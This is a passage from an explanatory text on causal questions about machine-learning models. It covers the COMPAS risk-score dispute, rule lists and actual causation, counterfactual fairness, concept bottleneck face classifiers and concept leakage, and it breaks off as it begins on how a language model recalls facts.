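The last three inputs are subscales, each calculated from several answers. Northpointe does not publish the weights or how it combines the answers into subscales. When the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica investigated COMPAS in 2016, the company described the basics of its formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary.

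The documented formula does not include race. But some of the questions are about things that may differ by race, such as how hard the defendant finds it to get a job that pays more than the minimum wage, or whether one of his parents was ever in prison.

When a formula is secret, even simple causal questions can be impossible to answer. The prisoner Glenn Rodríguez was refused parole and only afterwards noticed a mistake on his COMPAS form. He could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. Anyone with the formula could have checked this by correcting the entry and recalculating. Such mistakes are probably common. If each of 137 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 75% of forms contain at least one error.

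### Unequal errors and the vendor's reply

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. Judges there used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the defendant would be arrested again.

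| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored medium or high, among those not rearrested | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Scored low, among those rearrested | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Rearrested, among those scored medium or high | 63% | 59% |
| Rearrested, among all defendants | 51% | 39% |

The reporters emphasised the top two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. According to ProPublica, Northpointe replied that the test was unbiased because it was about equally accurate for both groups.

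Both sides described the numbers correctly, and no adjustment to the score could easily have satisfied them both. Suppose that, in each group, COMPAS had flagged 70% of the people who were later rearrested, and 60% of its flags had been right. With these rearrest rates, it would still have flagged 49% of the black defendants who were not rearrested and 30% of the white ones. The gap comes from the difference between the two groups' rearrest rates.

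*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a mistake the reporters made in building their dataset, which raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It distorts the share of flags that proved right, the kind of figure Northpointe relied on, but hardly affects the error rates in the top two rows.

These rates are all associations. They show that the errors fell unequally, but not whether race caused anyone's score.

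### Does the score depend on race?

ProPublica tried to answer that question with a regression. It used a defendant's race, age, sex, prior offences, type of charge and whether he was later rearrested to predict whether he had received a medium or high score. With the other variables held constant, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive such a score. For a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest, the regression implies a probability of about 26% if he is black and 18% if he is white.

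Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the regression is a second model that only imitates COMPAS. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these records, so a model that uses race could predict COMPAS scores well even if COMPAS calculated them from only age and criminal history.

Rudin and her colleagues then tried to reconstruct part of the formula. Someone with no criminal history before the current arrest should have the lowest score possible at his age, so the lower edge of a plot of scores against age should show what age alone contributes. The documentation implies a straight line, but the edge was curved. They subtracted this curve from everyone's score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. For the most accurate method, the typical error was 0.506 with race and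 0.520 without it. They hypothesize that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history, but only Northpointe can check this.

Rudin and colleagues also say that ProPublica's regression wrongly assumed a linear effect of age. ProPublica's published table does not fit this description, because it sorts defendants into three age bands, but those bands do not fully control for age. A 25-year-old scores about 0.8 points higher on the reconstructed curve than a 45-year-old with the same history, yet both fall into the middle band. Black defendants in the data tend to be younger, so the regression may have attributed some of the effect of age to race.

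Both analyses have a more basic limit because they compare people with the same criminal history. If race affects criminal history, then that history is a mediator, and holding it fixed removes the part of race's effect that runs through it, just as the weight on salary left out the effect of a raise on savings. Even a perfect reconstruction of the score that showed no dependence on race would therefore not show whether race had affected the score through a defendant's record. ProPublica's regression also holds later arrests fixed. These come after the score and may share causes with it, so adjusting for them could create an association between race and the score that doesn't reflect any effect of race.

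### A rule list in place of the score

Rudin concludes from the dispute that courts should stop using models whose workings outsiders have to guess. She argues that simple models usually predict as well as complex ones when the features are meaningful, as they are in criminal records. Judges also need to combine a score with what they know about the case. COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, and a judge who cannot see the formula may not realise this. Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

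Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper Rudin co-wrote, provide such a model for Broward County. Their program, CORELS, searches for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.005, an extra rule must correct at least 0.5% of the cases to earn its place. The program does not just stop at a good list, but proves that no other list built from the same conditions does better on the training data. One of its lists for predicting arrest within two years is:

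1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if he or she is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if he or she has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The researchers split 6,907 records into ten parts and tested a list on each part after learning it from the other nine. These lists were almost identical to the one above, except that the age band in the rule for two or three offences was 21 to 22. They were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, a difference much smaller than the variation between the ten parts. Predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right about 54% of the time, so neither figure is impressive. But none of eight other standard methods had a statistically significant advantage, which suggests that these records do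 not support much more accurate predictions.

In a separate run, the researchers let the program use race, but none of the optimal lists included it. The lists without race still made unequal errors, much like those of COMPAS. On average, Black defendants in the data were younger than white defendants and had more past crimes (4.4 compared with 2.6).

Angelino and colleagues found the same kind of disparity in COMPAS's error rates that ProPublica did, so *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) is too sweeping when it states that later work did not validate ProPublica's findings. The lists that Angelino and colleagues produced instead undermine the inference that unequal error rates mean COMPAS uses race.

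### When two causes are each enough

The list predicts that a 19-year-old man with four prior offences will be arrested. The obvious way to test whether his age caused the prediction is to check whether the prediction would have been different without the supposed cause, which lawyers call the but-for test. If he were 30, or a woman, the rule for more than three offences would still apply. If he had no prior offences, the rule for young men would flag him. No single feature passes the test, although a 30-year-old with no record would not be flagged.

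The but-for test fails whenever two causes are each enough to produce the outcome. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl 2008) describes a legal example in which two fires approach a house and one burns it down before the other arrives. The second fire would have burned the house anyway, but many juries would hold the first responsible. Halpern and Pearl try to define an "actual cause" in a way that gets such cases right. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) gives a simpler definition, under which X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

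1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set of other variables W such that, if W had kept the values it actually had and X had been different, the outcome would not have happened.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

X can be a single variable or several together. Halpern illustrates the definition with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Let W be the variable "Billy's rock hits the bottle", which was false in this case. If we keep W false and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause. If we remove Billy's throw while Suzy's rock still hits the bottle, it shatters anyway, so his throw is not an actual cause.

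To apply this definition to the defendant, we have to decide which variables describe the list. Suppose first that the only variables are his features and the prediction. If we change his age but keep his four offences fixed, the prediction stays the same, so his age alone is not an actual cause. His age and his offences together are a cause, because changing both removes the flag and changing only one does not. The same is true of his sex and his offences, so each of the three features is part of a cause.

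Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions of the definition also let W take values it did not actually have, with some restrictions. Under those versions, we can suppose he had no prior offences and then ask whether his age matters. It does, so his age counts as a cause by itself, as do his sex and his offences.

The causal verdict changes if we add variables for whether each rule decided the case. The rule for young men comes first, so the rule for more than three offences did not decide this case. Like Billy's rock, it would have had its effect only if the other had not had its effect first. If we keep "the rule for more than three offences decided the case" false and change the man's age to 30, the prediction becomes "no arrest". His age is now an actual cause by itself, as is his sex, while his four offences are not part of any cause.

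| Test | Age 19 | Male | Four prior offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Earlier Halpern–Pearl versions, ignoring the order of the rules | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Halpern's 2015 version, ignoring the order | Part of a cause | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |
| Halpern's 2015 version, following the order | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| The same, with the rule for more than three offences moved to the top | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause |

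Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that two closely related models can give different verdicts. They consider this an advantage because it focuses the argument on which model better represents the situation. The order of events in the rock example is a physical fact, but the order of rules in this list is close to arbitrary. Every rule but the last predicts arrest, so rearranging those rules changes no prediction, and the program returned the same rules in different orders for different parts of the data.

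Angelino and colleagues call rule lists interpretable because the rules provide a reason for each prediction. For this defendant, the first matching rule gives only one of two sufficient reasons, and the order of the rules determines which. A court would learn more from being told that he was flagged both for being a man under 21 and, separately, for having more than three prior offences. If he then proved that two of those offences were someone else's, the court would know at once that the prediction still stood.

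This answer resembles an older legal test, NESS, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. His age and sex form one such set, and his four offences form another. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, showed that a definition based on this test agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition under conditions that held in all the examples he and Pearl had considered. He also argues that to identify causes we need to know what is normal as well as the structural equations. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, counts dozens of attempts to improve on Pearl's account and proposes another. With the complete model, we can therefore work out what would happen under every change to the inputs, but we still have to decide what counts as "the" cause.

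### Race behind the recorded offences

Anyone who reads the list can see that it does not use race, so editing a defendant's recorded race cannot change the prediction. But a defendant who asks whether race caused his score may be asking whether race affected his record. If police stop black people more often than white people who behave in the same way, a black defendant will have more recorded offences for the same conduct.

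Counterfactual fairness, the criterion from Kusner and colleagues that the opening section mentioned, covers this possibility. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair to a person with protected attribute A = a and other features X = x if

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. U stands for the unobserved factors, and the subscript A←a′ means that we set the attribute to a′ and let everything it affects respond. In short, given all we know about this person, the prediction would have been the same if he had belonged to another group. A predictor that uses only features that the attribute does not affect always meets this standard.

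The list flags a 30-year-old black man with four prior offences. Suppose that race affects only the rate at which police record offences, and that the number of recorded offences is proportional to that rate. We can then estimate how many recorded offences he would have if he were white, using the same steps as for the loan applicant's savings. If police recorded white people's offences at three-quarters of the rate for black people, he would have three, and the list would not flag him. If the rates were equal, he would still have four. The list is therefore unfair to him in the first case and fair in the second, even though the list and his record are the same in both.

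The policing rate makes no difference for the 19-year-old, because the rule for young men flags him whatever his record. On these assumptions, the list is therefore counterfactually fair to him. That may not satisfy him, since the criterion allows a prediction based on age and sex.

Race could affect a prediction by several routes, and they call for different evidence.

| Route | Rule list | COMPAS |
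|---|---|---|
| Race is an input | No | Not in the documented formula |
| Race affects how often police record offences | Through prior offences | Through criminal history |
| Race affects schooling, work and housing, and these affect conduct | Through prior offences | Through criminal history and the answers about jobs and family |
| Race affects rearrests in the training data, which then shape the rules | Possible | Less direct, because experts designed the formula |

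Kusner and colleagues' basic criterion counts every causal route from race to a person's features. Some people would accept a prediction that reflects what a defendant did, even if unequal schooling made him more likely to do it, but would reject one that reflects unequal policing. Variants of the criterion therefore block only the routes that someone has judged unfair. To apply them, an analyst must separate what a defendant did from how much of it police recorded, which is impossible with arrest records alone. Four recorded offences could mean that police recorded 40% of ten offences or 80% of five. Identifying the effect of policing requires other evidence, such as surveys that ask people what offences they have committed, and an assumption that people of all races answer those surveys equally honestly.

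The formula takes the finished predictor as given, so it does not cover the route through the training data. Both ProPublica and Angelino and colleagues measured reoffending by new arrests or charges. Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend, and police catch 80% of reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The records will show rates of 40% and 30%, and a model trained on them will learn to give higher predictions to people whose features are typical of the more heavily policed group. Testing on more of the same records would not reveal the problem, because the model would be predicting arrests correctly.

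Counterfactual fairness can also conflict with ProPublica's standard, which compares error rates. Rudin and colleagues show that a model based on age alone is as unfair as COMPAS by that standard. Race does not cause a person's age, so the same model is counterfactually fair. But everyone in the data had been arrested. If police are especially likely to arrest young black men, policing helped create the age difference between black and white defendants, and the age-only model's unequal errors partly reflect that policing.

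### Can we change someone's race and keep the rest?

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to the counterfactual itself. To ask what would have happened if the defendant had been white, we have to imagine changing the person's race and keeping everything else about them the same. She argues that race is not a trait we can change in this way, because being black in America partly consists of occupying a social position, which includes how institutions such as the police treat people. On this view, frequent police stops are part of what makes race the category it is, rather than a separate effect of it. The philosopher Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a similar argument against causal diagrams in machine learning. They argue that drawing an arrow from a social category to one of the things that make it up is a mistake, like saying that being a bachelor causes a man to be unmarried.

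If they are right, the formula for counterfactual fairness has no definite value for the 30-year-old. Nobody can say which of his features should stay the same when his race changes, because some of those features are part of what his race is.

Kohler-Hausmann objects that the equations misdescribe what race is. Defenders of causal methods can reply that a cause does not have to be something we can manipulate. The moon causes tides, though nobody can move it. But this reply answers a different objection, that changing a person's race is impossible in practice.

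A more promising reply considers perceived race instead of race itself. In some experiments on discrimination, researchers send employers identical applications under names that suggest different races. This changes the employer's belief about the applicant's race without having to change the applicant's race. The same approach could show whether a police officer would have stopped a driver if he had thought the driver was white. It cannot be applied to the rule list, which has no information about how anyone looks.

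For a risk score, it seems best to name exactly what would change. We can ask what the 30-year-old's record would be if police recorded offences in his neighbourhood at three-quarters of the current rate, rather than what it would be if he were white. The calculation is the same and the answer is still three offences, but a police department could make this change. We would still have to decide on moral and historical grounds whether the difference in policing amounts to racial discrimination, and Kohler-Hausmann could fairly say that this was her point.

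### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Even the narrow question of whether a model uses race may have more than one answer that fits the data. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici developed a method that examines all models of a given type whose error is close to the lowest possible. To measure how much a model relies on race, they shuffle race among the people in the data and divide the model's error after shuffling by its error before. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on race. The method then finds the range of ratios across these models, from the one that relies on race least to the one that relies on it most.

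This is useful for a secret model like COMPAS, because if every good imitation of it needed race, outsiders would have evidence that COMPAS uses race or something closely tied to it. Rudin and colleagues report that Fisher and his co-authors searched accurate imitations for the ones that depend on race the most and the least. For each model that Rudin and colleagues built with race, they found one without it that was almost as accurate, which suggests that an accurate imitation need not depend on race. ProPublica's regression is one member of such a set, so its weight on race is little evidence of how much the others depend on it. The measure also has the same limitation as reading the list, because a model that never uses race has a ratio of exactly 1 even if unequal policing has shaped every record it uses.

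Transparent models can differ in the same way. When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and prior offences as inputs, CORELS produced a list that predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three. This list was again about as accurate as COMPAS.

| Defendant | List using age, sex and prior offences | List using age and prior offences |
|---|---|---|
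| Man of 19, four prior offences | Flagged on two grounds, each enough | Flagged, and only his offences pass the but-for test |
| Man of 19, no prior offences | Flagged, and his age and sex both pass the but-for test | Not flagged |
| Man of 24, two prior offences | Not flagged | Flagged, and his age and offences both pass the but-for test |

We can see exactly how each list makes its predictions. But whether the first man's age had anything to do with his flag depends on which list the court adopted, and the accuracy figures give no strong reason to prefer either. Rudin's proposed rule would exclude COMPAS but would not settle which list to use. That choice determines whether the court sees the 19-year-old with no record as likely to be arrested.

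## A face classifier built on named concepts: what if the person had smiled?

The rule lists for Broward County used recorded facts, such as age and prior offences. A face classifier takes in only pixels, so it has no "smiling" input to edit. Concept-based models are meant to supply one. They first predict named concepts from the image, such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones", and then predict the label from those concepts.

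*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which gave the best-known design its name, applied it to photographs of birds and X-rays of knees. From each X-ray, the model predicts ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and uses them to grade the severity of osteoarthritis. A radiologist who sees a bone spur that the model missed can correct that prediction, and the model recalculates the grade. Researchers call this a concept intervention.

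A concept intervention looks like Pearl's do(smiling = 0), which is why people expected these models to answer what-if questions, but it changes one entry and leaves the others as they were. Suppose a classifier calls a face attractive if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones, and a photograph shows a man with both. If we change his entry to "not smiling", the output stays "attractive" because the entry for cheekbones hasn't changed. But smiling lifts the cheeks, so without the smile his cheekbones might not have looked high either. The loan applicant had the same problem when she changed her salary on the form but not her savings.

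### Models that fit the same data and disagree

Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, define what it would take for a type of model to answer such a question. In their definition, a "model" includes more than the classifier. It also includes equations for how the concepts affect one another and how they produce the image. Let V be the named concepts, X the image and Ŷ the predicted label. A class of models is causally interpretable for a question Q if

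Q^{M₁} = Q^{M₂} for all M₁ and M₂ in the class with P^{M₁}(V, X, Ŷ) = P^{M₂}(V, X, Ŷ)

Any two models in the class that fit the same data must give the same answer. That is, the answer must be identifiable under assumptions that include the model's design.

For example, they ask whether the classifier would still call the smiling man with high cheekbones attractive if he had not smiled. They write this as P(Ŷ_{S=0} = 1 | X = x), where S stands for smiling.

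The first example uses two black-box models, which go straight from pixels to label. An unobserved factor, say a good mood, determines whether a person smiles and also affects the picture in other ways, such as brightening the eyes. One classifier responds to the smile and the other to the remaining signs of the mood. In the data, people smile exactly when they are in a good mood, so the classifiers agree on every picture. If the man had not smiled but had still been in a good mood, the first would return 0 and the second 1.

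Unlike the two risk-score rule lists in the previous section, which were about equally accurate but disagreed about some defendants, these two classifiers agree on every face in the data. They differ only on faces missing from the data, just as asthmatics whom the hospital had sent home were missing from the pneumonia records. Hwang and colleagues prove that this problem affects black-box models for every concept, because changing any concept also changes the image.

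The second example uses the concept-based rule above, under which a smile or high cheekbones is enough. Two versions of the equations describe how smiling affects cheekbones. In the first, one bodily factor determines whether a person's cheekbones look high during a smile, and an unrelated factor determines whether they look high otherwise. In the second, high cheekbones always require one factor, and a person who isn't smiling also needs another.

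| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| High cheekbones among people who smile | 60% | 60% |
| High cheekbones among people who do not smile | 30% | 60% × 50% = 30% |
| Chance that this man's cheekbones would look high without the smile | 30% | 50% |

The last row follows from abduction, action and prediction. Without a smile, the classifier would label him attractive only if his cheekbones still looked high. In the first version, his high cheekbones during a smile reveal nothing about the unrelated factor, so the probability is 0.3, the same as for anyone else. In the second, they reveal that he has the factor that is always required. He needs only the other one, which half of all people have, so the probability is 0.5.

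An earlier version by Hwang and colleagues, a May 2025 technical report, has 0.2 instead of 0.3. This appears to be a slip, because the report gives the same probabilities and the October 2025 version has 0.3. The example works with either number. If smiling and cheekbones have no hidden common cause, other equations that fit the data give any answer from 0 to 0.5, all below the 1 that the concept intervention gave.

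Both versions contain the same classifier, and anyone can read its rule. They disagree about faces.

### Which concepts the classifier may use

Hwang and colleagues then show how to choose the concepts so that the disagreement cannot arise. Let W be the concepts that the question changes, T the concepts that the classifier uses, and ND(W) the concepts that W does not affect. The class is causally interpretable for the question if and only if

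T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W)

The classifier may therefore use only the changed concepts and any concepts they do not affect. To answer a question about smiling, it may use smiling and gender but not cheekbones, which smiling affects.

If the classifier also uses cheekbones, we can still use it to answer a narrower question: what would it have predicted if the man had not smiled but had kept his high cheekbones? This question sets both concepts, so it is about the direct effect of the smile, whereas the original was about the total effect. The paper's list of questions that this classifier can answer omits changing smiling and cheekbones together but includes changing smiling and gender together. This is probably a misprint, because the criterion rules out changing smiling and gender together, since the cheekbones would still respond to the smile.

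When the criterion holds, the answer has a closed formula:

P(Ŷ_{w′} | x) = Σₜ P(Ŷ | w′ ∩ T, t \ W) P(t | x)

Here w′ is the new value of the changed concepts, and t runs over the possible values of the concepts the classifier uses. The term P(t | x) is the probability that the image shows those values. The other term is the classifier's output once the changed concepts take their new values. Suppose the concept stage gives a 90% probability that a face is a man's, and the classifier gives an unsmiling man a 30% chance of being attractive and an unsmiling woman 50%. If this person had not smiled, the predicted chance of being attractive would be 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 50% = 32%.

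This calculation is an ordinary concept intervention averaged over uncertainty about the other concepts, so the theorem specifies when such an intervention gives the right counterfactual answer and when it does not.

A developer who wants to answer several questions keeps only the concepts that appear in W ∪ ND(W) for every question. Hwang and colleagues prove that this gives a single largest permissible set. For smiling, this set can include age and hair colour as well as gender. The developer has to know what smiling affects but not what causes it. In the example data, about 69% of women and 50% of men smile. A hidden factor could influence both gender and smiling, or gender could influence smiling directly. A classifier that uses only these two concepts gives the same answer either way.

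The criterion also implies a trade-off between the concepts a classifier uses and the questions that can be answered about it. Adding a concept never increases the number of answerable questions, and adding a question never enlarges the set of permissible concepts. The amount of accuracy lost depends on which concepts are excluded. Suppose the true labels in the example follow the rule "smiling or high cheekbones". A classifier with all three concepts is always right. One limited to smiling and gender misses the 12% of people who have high cheekbones but do not smile, so it can be right at most 88% of the time. Leaving out cheekbones would not have reduced accuracy if they had carried no information about the label beyond smiling and gender.

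The smaller classifier also works differently. If it returns probabilities, it gives every smiling face 100% and every unsmiling face 30%, so a smile always adds 70 percentage points. Under the original rule, a smile adds nothing for someone whose cheekbones look high even without one. In the smaller classifier, the effect of smiling includes part of the effect of cheekbones, which is the problem Caruana expected from removing asthma from the pneumonia records. The developer gets a definite answer, but about a different classifier, for which the hard question about cheekbones does not arise.

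### Coloured digits and celebrity faces

Hwang and colleagues generated 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits from their own equations so that they could compare answers with the truth. The concepts were whether the digit was high (5 to 9) or low (0 to 4), which of two colours it had, and whether a bar appeared at the top. High digits usually caused a bar. Digit and colour were correlated, but neither caused the other. The label was positive if there was a bar or if the digit had the colour more typical of the other group, and the researchers flipped 10% of the labels at random.

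Four classifiers were trained, each on a different set of concepts. The published equations imply the following limits on the accuracy of a classifier that is given the true concepts.

| Concepts used | Best possible accuracy | Can it answer "what if the digit had been different?" |
|---|---|---|
| Bar, digit and colour | 90% | No |
| Digit and colour | 85% | Yes |
| Bar and digit | 73% | No |
| Digit only | 69% | Yes |

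The classifier with all three concepts was the most accurate in the experiment, but its estimated answers to the question about the digit were far from the truth. For example, it labels a picture of a 7 with a bar, in the colour more typical of low digits, as positive. With a low digit, the colour would be typical, so the prediction would depend only on the bar. Editing only the digit leaves the bar in place, so the label stays positive. But according to the equations, more than 99% of such pictures would have had no bar if the digit had been low, so the label would almost always have been negative.

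The classifiers without the bar gave correct answers. All four classifiers gave correct answers about changing the colour, which affects neither of the other concepts. The results of a second test, in which the bar affected the colour, also fitted the theory.

The researchers then used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities with 40 annotated attributes, to predict whether a face was annotated "attractive". They assumed that smiling raises the cheekbones and opens the mouth, so their own classifier used only smiling and gender. One comparison classifier added cheekbones, and another added both cheekbones and the open mouth. The estimated effect of smiling on attractiveness was consistently positive with their classifier, but often not with the other two.

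Hwang and colleagues count the consistent result in their favour because it agrees with common sense. That is weak evidence, since a faithful explanation has to match what the classifier does, even when that conflicts with common sense. They acknowledge that nobody knows the true counterfactual answers for real faces. Their pictures of the same people smiling, made with GPT-4o's image generator, only illustrate the question. The real test of the theory is therefore the experiment with digits, because there the researchers knew which concepts caused which.

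### Running one trained network

Hwang and colleagues state the conclusion more strongly on their conference poster: "Existing models cannot answer their own counterfactual questions." This does not follow from the theorem, which concerns what observational data can determine about a whole class of models. Someone who has one trained network can also run it on artificial pictures.

In the first example, if we erase the man's smile and leave his bright eyes, one black-box classifier returns 0 and the other returns 1. We can therefore find out which classifier we have by running it once with this change, which we could not do from the data.

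The second example is harder because a smile, unlike a marker on an X-ray, affects other parts of the picture. Anyone who removes it, by hand or with an image generator, has to assume how much the cheeks, mouth and skin around the eyes would change. The network's output on the edited picture is exact, but it can be used to answer the question about the man only if those assumptions are right.

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) makes this requirement explicit. It explains a finished model using a separate causal model of the concepts. An exact counterfactual answer requires the causal model's full equations, which usually have to come from subject experts and can't be checked automatically. Less information may still be enough to calculate a range, such as the 0 to 50% for the man's cheekbones.

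Faces have one advantage over the drug example, because a researcher could photograph the man again when he isn't smiling. The second photograph would show whether his cheekbones still look high. If nothing else relevant about his face had changed, that yes or no would replace both the 30% and the 50%. CelebA's annotations alone cannot provide this answer.

Sani et al., in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, address the more general question of how analysts who can only query a model can distinguish features that influence its predictions from features that merely vary with them. They use data on named features and the model's outputs to learn a causal graph that allows for hidden common causes. For faces, the graph might show that smiling affects the output, but not what the output would have been for this man if he had smiled.

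### Scores that carry hidden information

The theorem also assumes that the classifier receives the concept itself, so that "smiling" is either true or false. In practice, a network calculates a score for each concept from the pixels, and this score can also contain information about other things, which researchers call leakage. Suppose that smiling women get a smile score of about 0.9 and smiling men about 0.8. Both scores mean "smiling", but the second stage of the model can use the difference to tell women from men.

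*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes two forms of leakage. Let Cᵢ be the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it, and Y the label. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B.

- Leakage between concepts: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The representation of smiling reveals more about cheekbones, for example, than the smile itself does.
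- Leakage about the task: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The representation of smiling reveals more about the label than the smile itself does.

Either form of leakage could undermine the method of Hwang and colleagues. A developer can remove "high cheekbones" from the list of concepts, but the smile score may still depend on how high the cheekbones look. The classifier then uses part of the image that it was not supposed to use, which makes it close to a hybrid model, one that uses the image as well as the concepts. Hwang and colleagues prove that a hybrid model is never causally interpretable.

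One sign of leakage is accuracy above the best that anyone could achieve from the true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that concept-based models sometimes exceed this limit, and uses the excess as a measure of leakage. In the invented example, the limit was 88% for a classifier using smiling and gender. If a trained version reached 95% on a large test set, its scores would have to contain other information, probably about cheekbones. The measure does not apply to models that deliberately include an extra channel for other information.

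Accurate concept predictions do not rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test that adds concepts in order of their correlation with the label, starting with the least correlated. At each step, it trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the model's predicted concepts. If the predicted concepts are better at predicting the label, they contain information that the true ones do not. Espinosa Zarlenga also describes work by Margeloiu and colleagues, whose saliency maps suggested that accurate concept predictors do not rely only on the features belonging to each concept. The earlier doubts about saliency maps apply to that finding.

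*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes two common ways to train these models. In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concepts alone. In joint training, it learns from the predicted scores while the first stage is still changing, so the first stage can learn to pass on any information that helps predict the label. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which joint training caused considerable leakage of this kind even though the researchers had removed the correlations between concepts.

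Another remedy is to round each score to yes or no before the second stage, a design that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. This would remove the difference between 0.9 and 0.8, but not the information carried by mistakes. If the first stage sometimes mislabels high cheekbones as a smile, even the rounded smile entry contains some information about cheekbones.

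Espinosa Zarlenga thinks that eliminating leakage would be a mistake, because the named concepts rarely contain everything a task requires. A model cannot reliably recognise reptiles, for example, if its concepts don't include "scales". When tests on bird photographs used fewer concepts, the models that limited leakage lost the most accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore defends "benign" leakage, which adds useful information without spoiling concept interventions. To encourage it, developers would train a model to predict the label well even after someone replaces all its concepts with the correct values.

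This is a good argument about correcting mistakes. A radiologist who fills in a missing bone spur wants a more accurate grade, and she does not mind if the model also uses something unnamed. The question about the man's smile is different because the entry "smiling" was already correct, and we want to know what would have happened if the fact had been different. A model can become more accurate whenever people correct its concepts and still give the wrong answer about the smile, because the unnamed information still comes from the original picture.

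### Building causes into the concepts

Several newer designs connect the concepts to one another instead of passing them all separately to the last stage. *Causal Concept Graph Models* presents models that let people inspect the chain from concept to concept, and reports that they generalise as well as opaque ones. In such a model, an edit to "smiling" can change "high cheekbones" automatically. But the edit changes only what the model calculates from "smiling", and the order of calculation may not match cause and effect in the world. If the model calculates "smiling" from "high cheekbones", removing the smile will leave the cheekbones as they were.

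In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) criticise ordinary concept-based models for ignoring the true causal mechanisms behind their data, and propose a class of models meant to respect them. Getting the causal arrows right would be an improvement, but it would not settle the man's case, because both versions of the equations in the table have the same arrow from smiling to cheekbones and still give different answers, 30% and 50%.

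Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, try to make sure that the concepts a model reports are the ones that drive its output. They keep an existing network fixed and train a concept stage and a new output stage on top of it. Each concept is represented by a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector's length shows whether the concept is present, and its direction shows how the concept appears in this case. The output stage receives only these vectors. Training penalizes the model if the separate contributions of the present concepts don't add up to the correct output. It also penalizes the model if the output changes when an absent concept's vector is replaced with one typical of its presence.

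Rountree and colleagues evaluate the method on aircraft control, a driving game and bird photographs. They state that they measure how concepts affect the output within the model itself. For a face, this would be how much the smile vector changes the output while the cheekbone vector stays the same, which is again the direct effect.

The penalty on absent concepts would cause another problem for the question about smiling. If a photograph is labelled "not smiling", training pushes the model to give the same output when someone switches the smile vector on. For unsmiling people, the model would then tend to predict that smiling would make no difference, even if a smile would have changed the original network's output.

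## A fact recalled by a language model: which part of the network produced it?

Unlike the concept-based face classifiers, a language model has no stage set aside for named concepts. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next word. Given "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a good model will continue with "Seattle", so something inside it must link the tower to the city.

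Moraffah and colleagues raise the same kind of question about neural networks in general when they ask what effect the n-th filter of the m-th layer has on the predictions. In an image network, a filter is a component that responds to one pattern anywhere in a picture. They dismiss the obvious experiment, removing the filter and retraining the network, because it would take too much computation to be practical.

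But retraining produces a different network that has learned to work without the filter. Changing the filter's output in the trained network and running it again takes less computation, but interpreting the result is harder.

### Why reading every weight is not enough

GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters, and anyone can download and read them all. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state. Each of its 48 layers updates the hidden state by addition:

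new state = old state + attention + MLP

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token separately.

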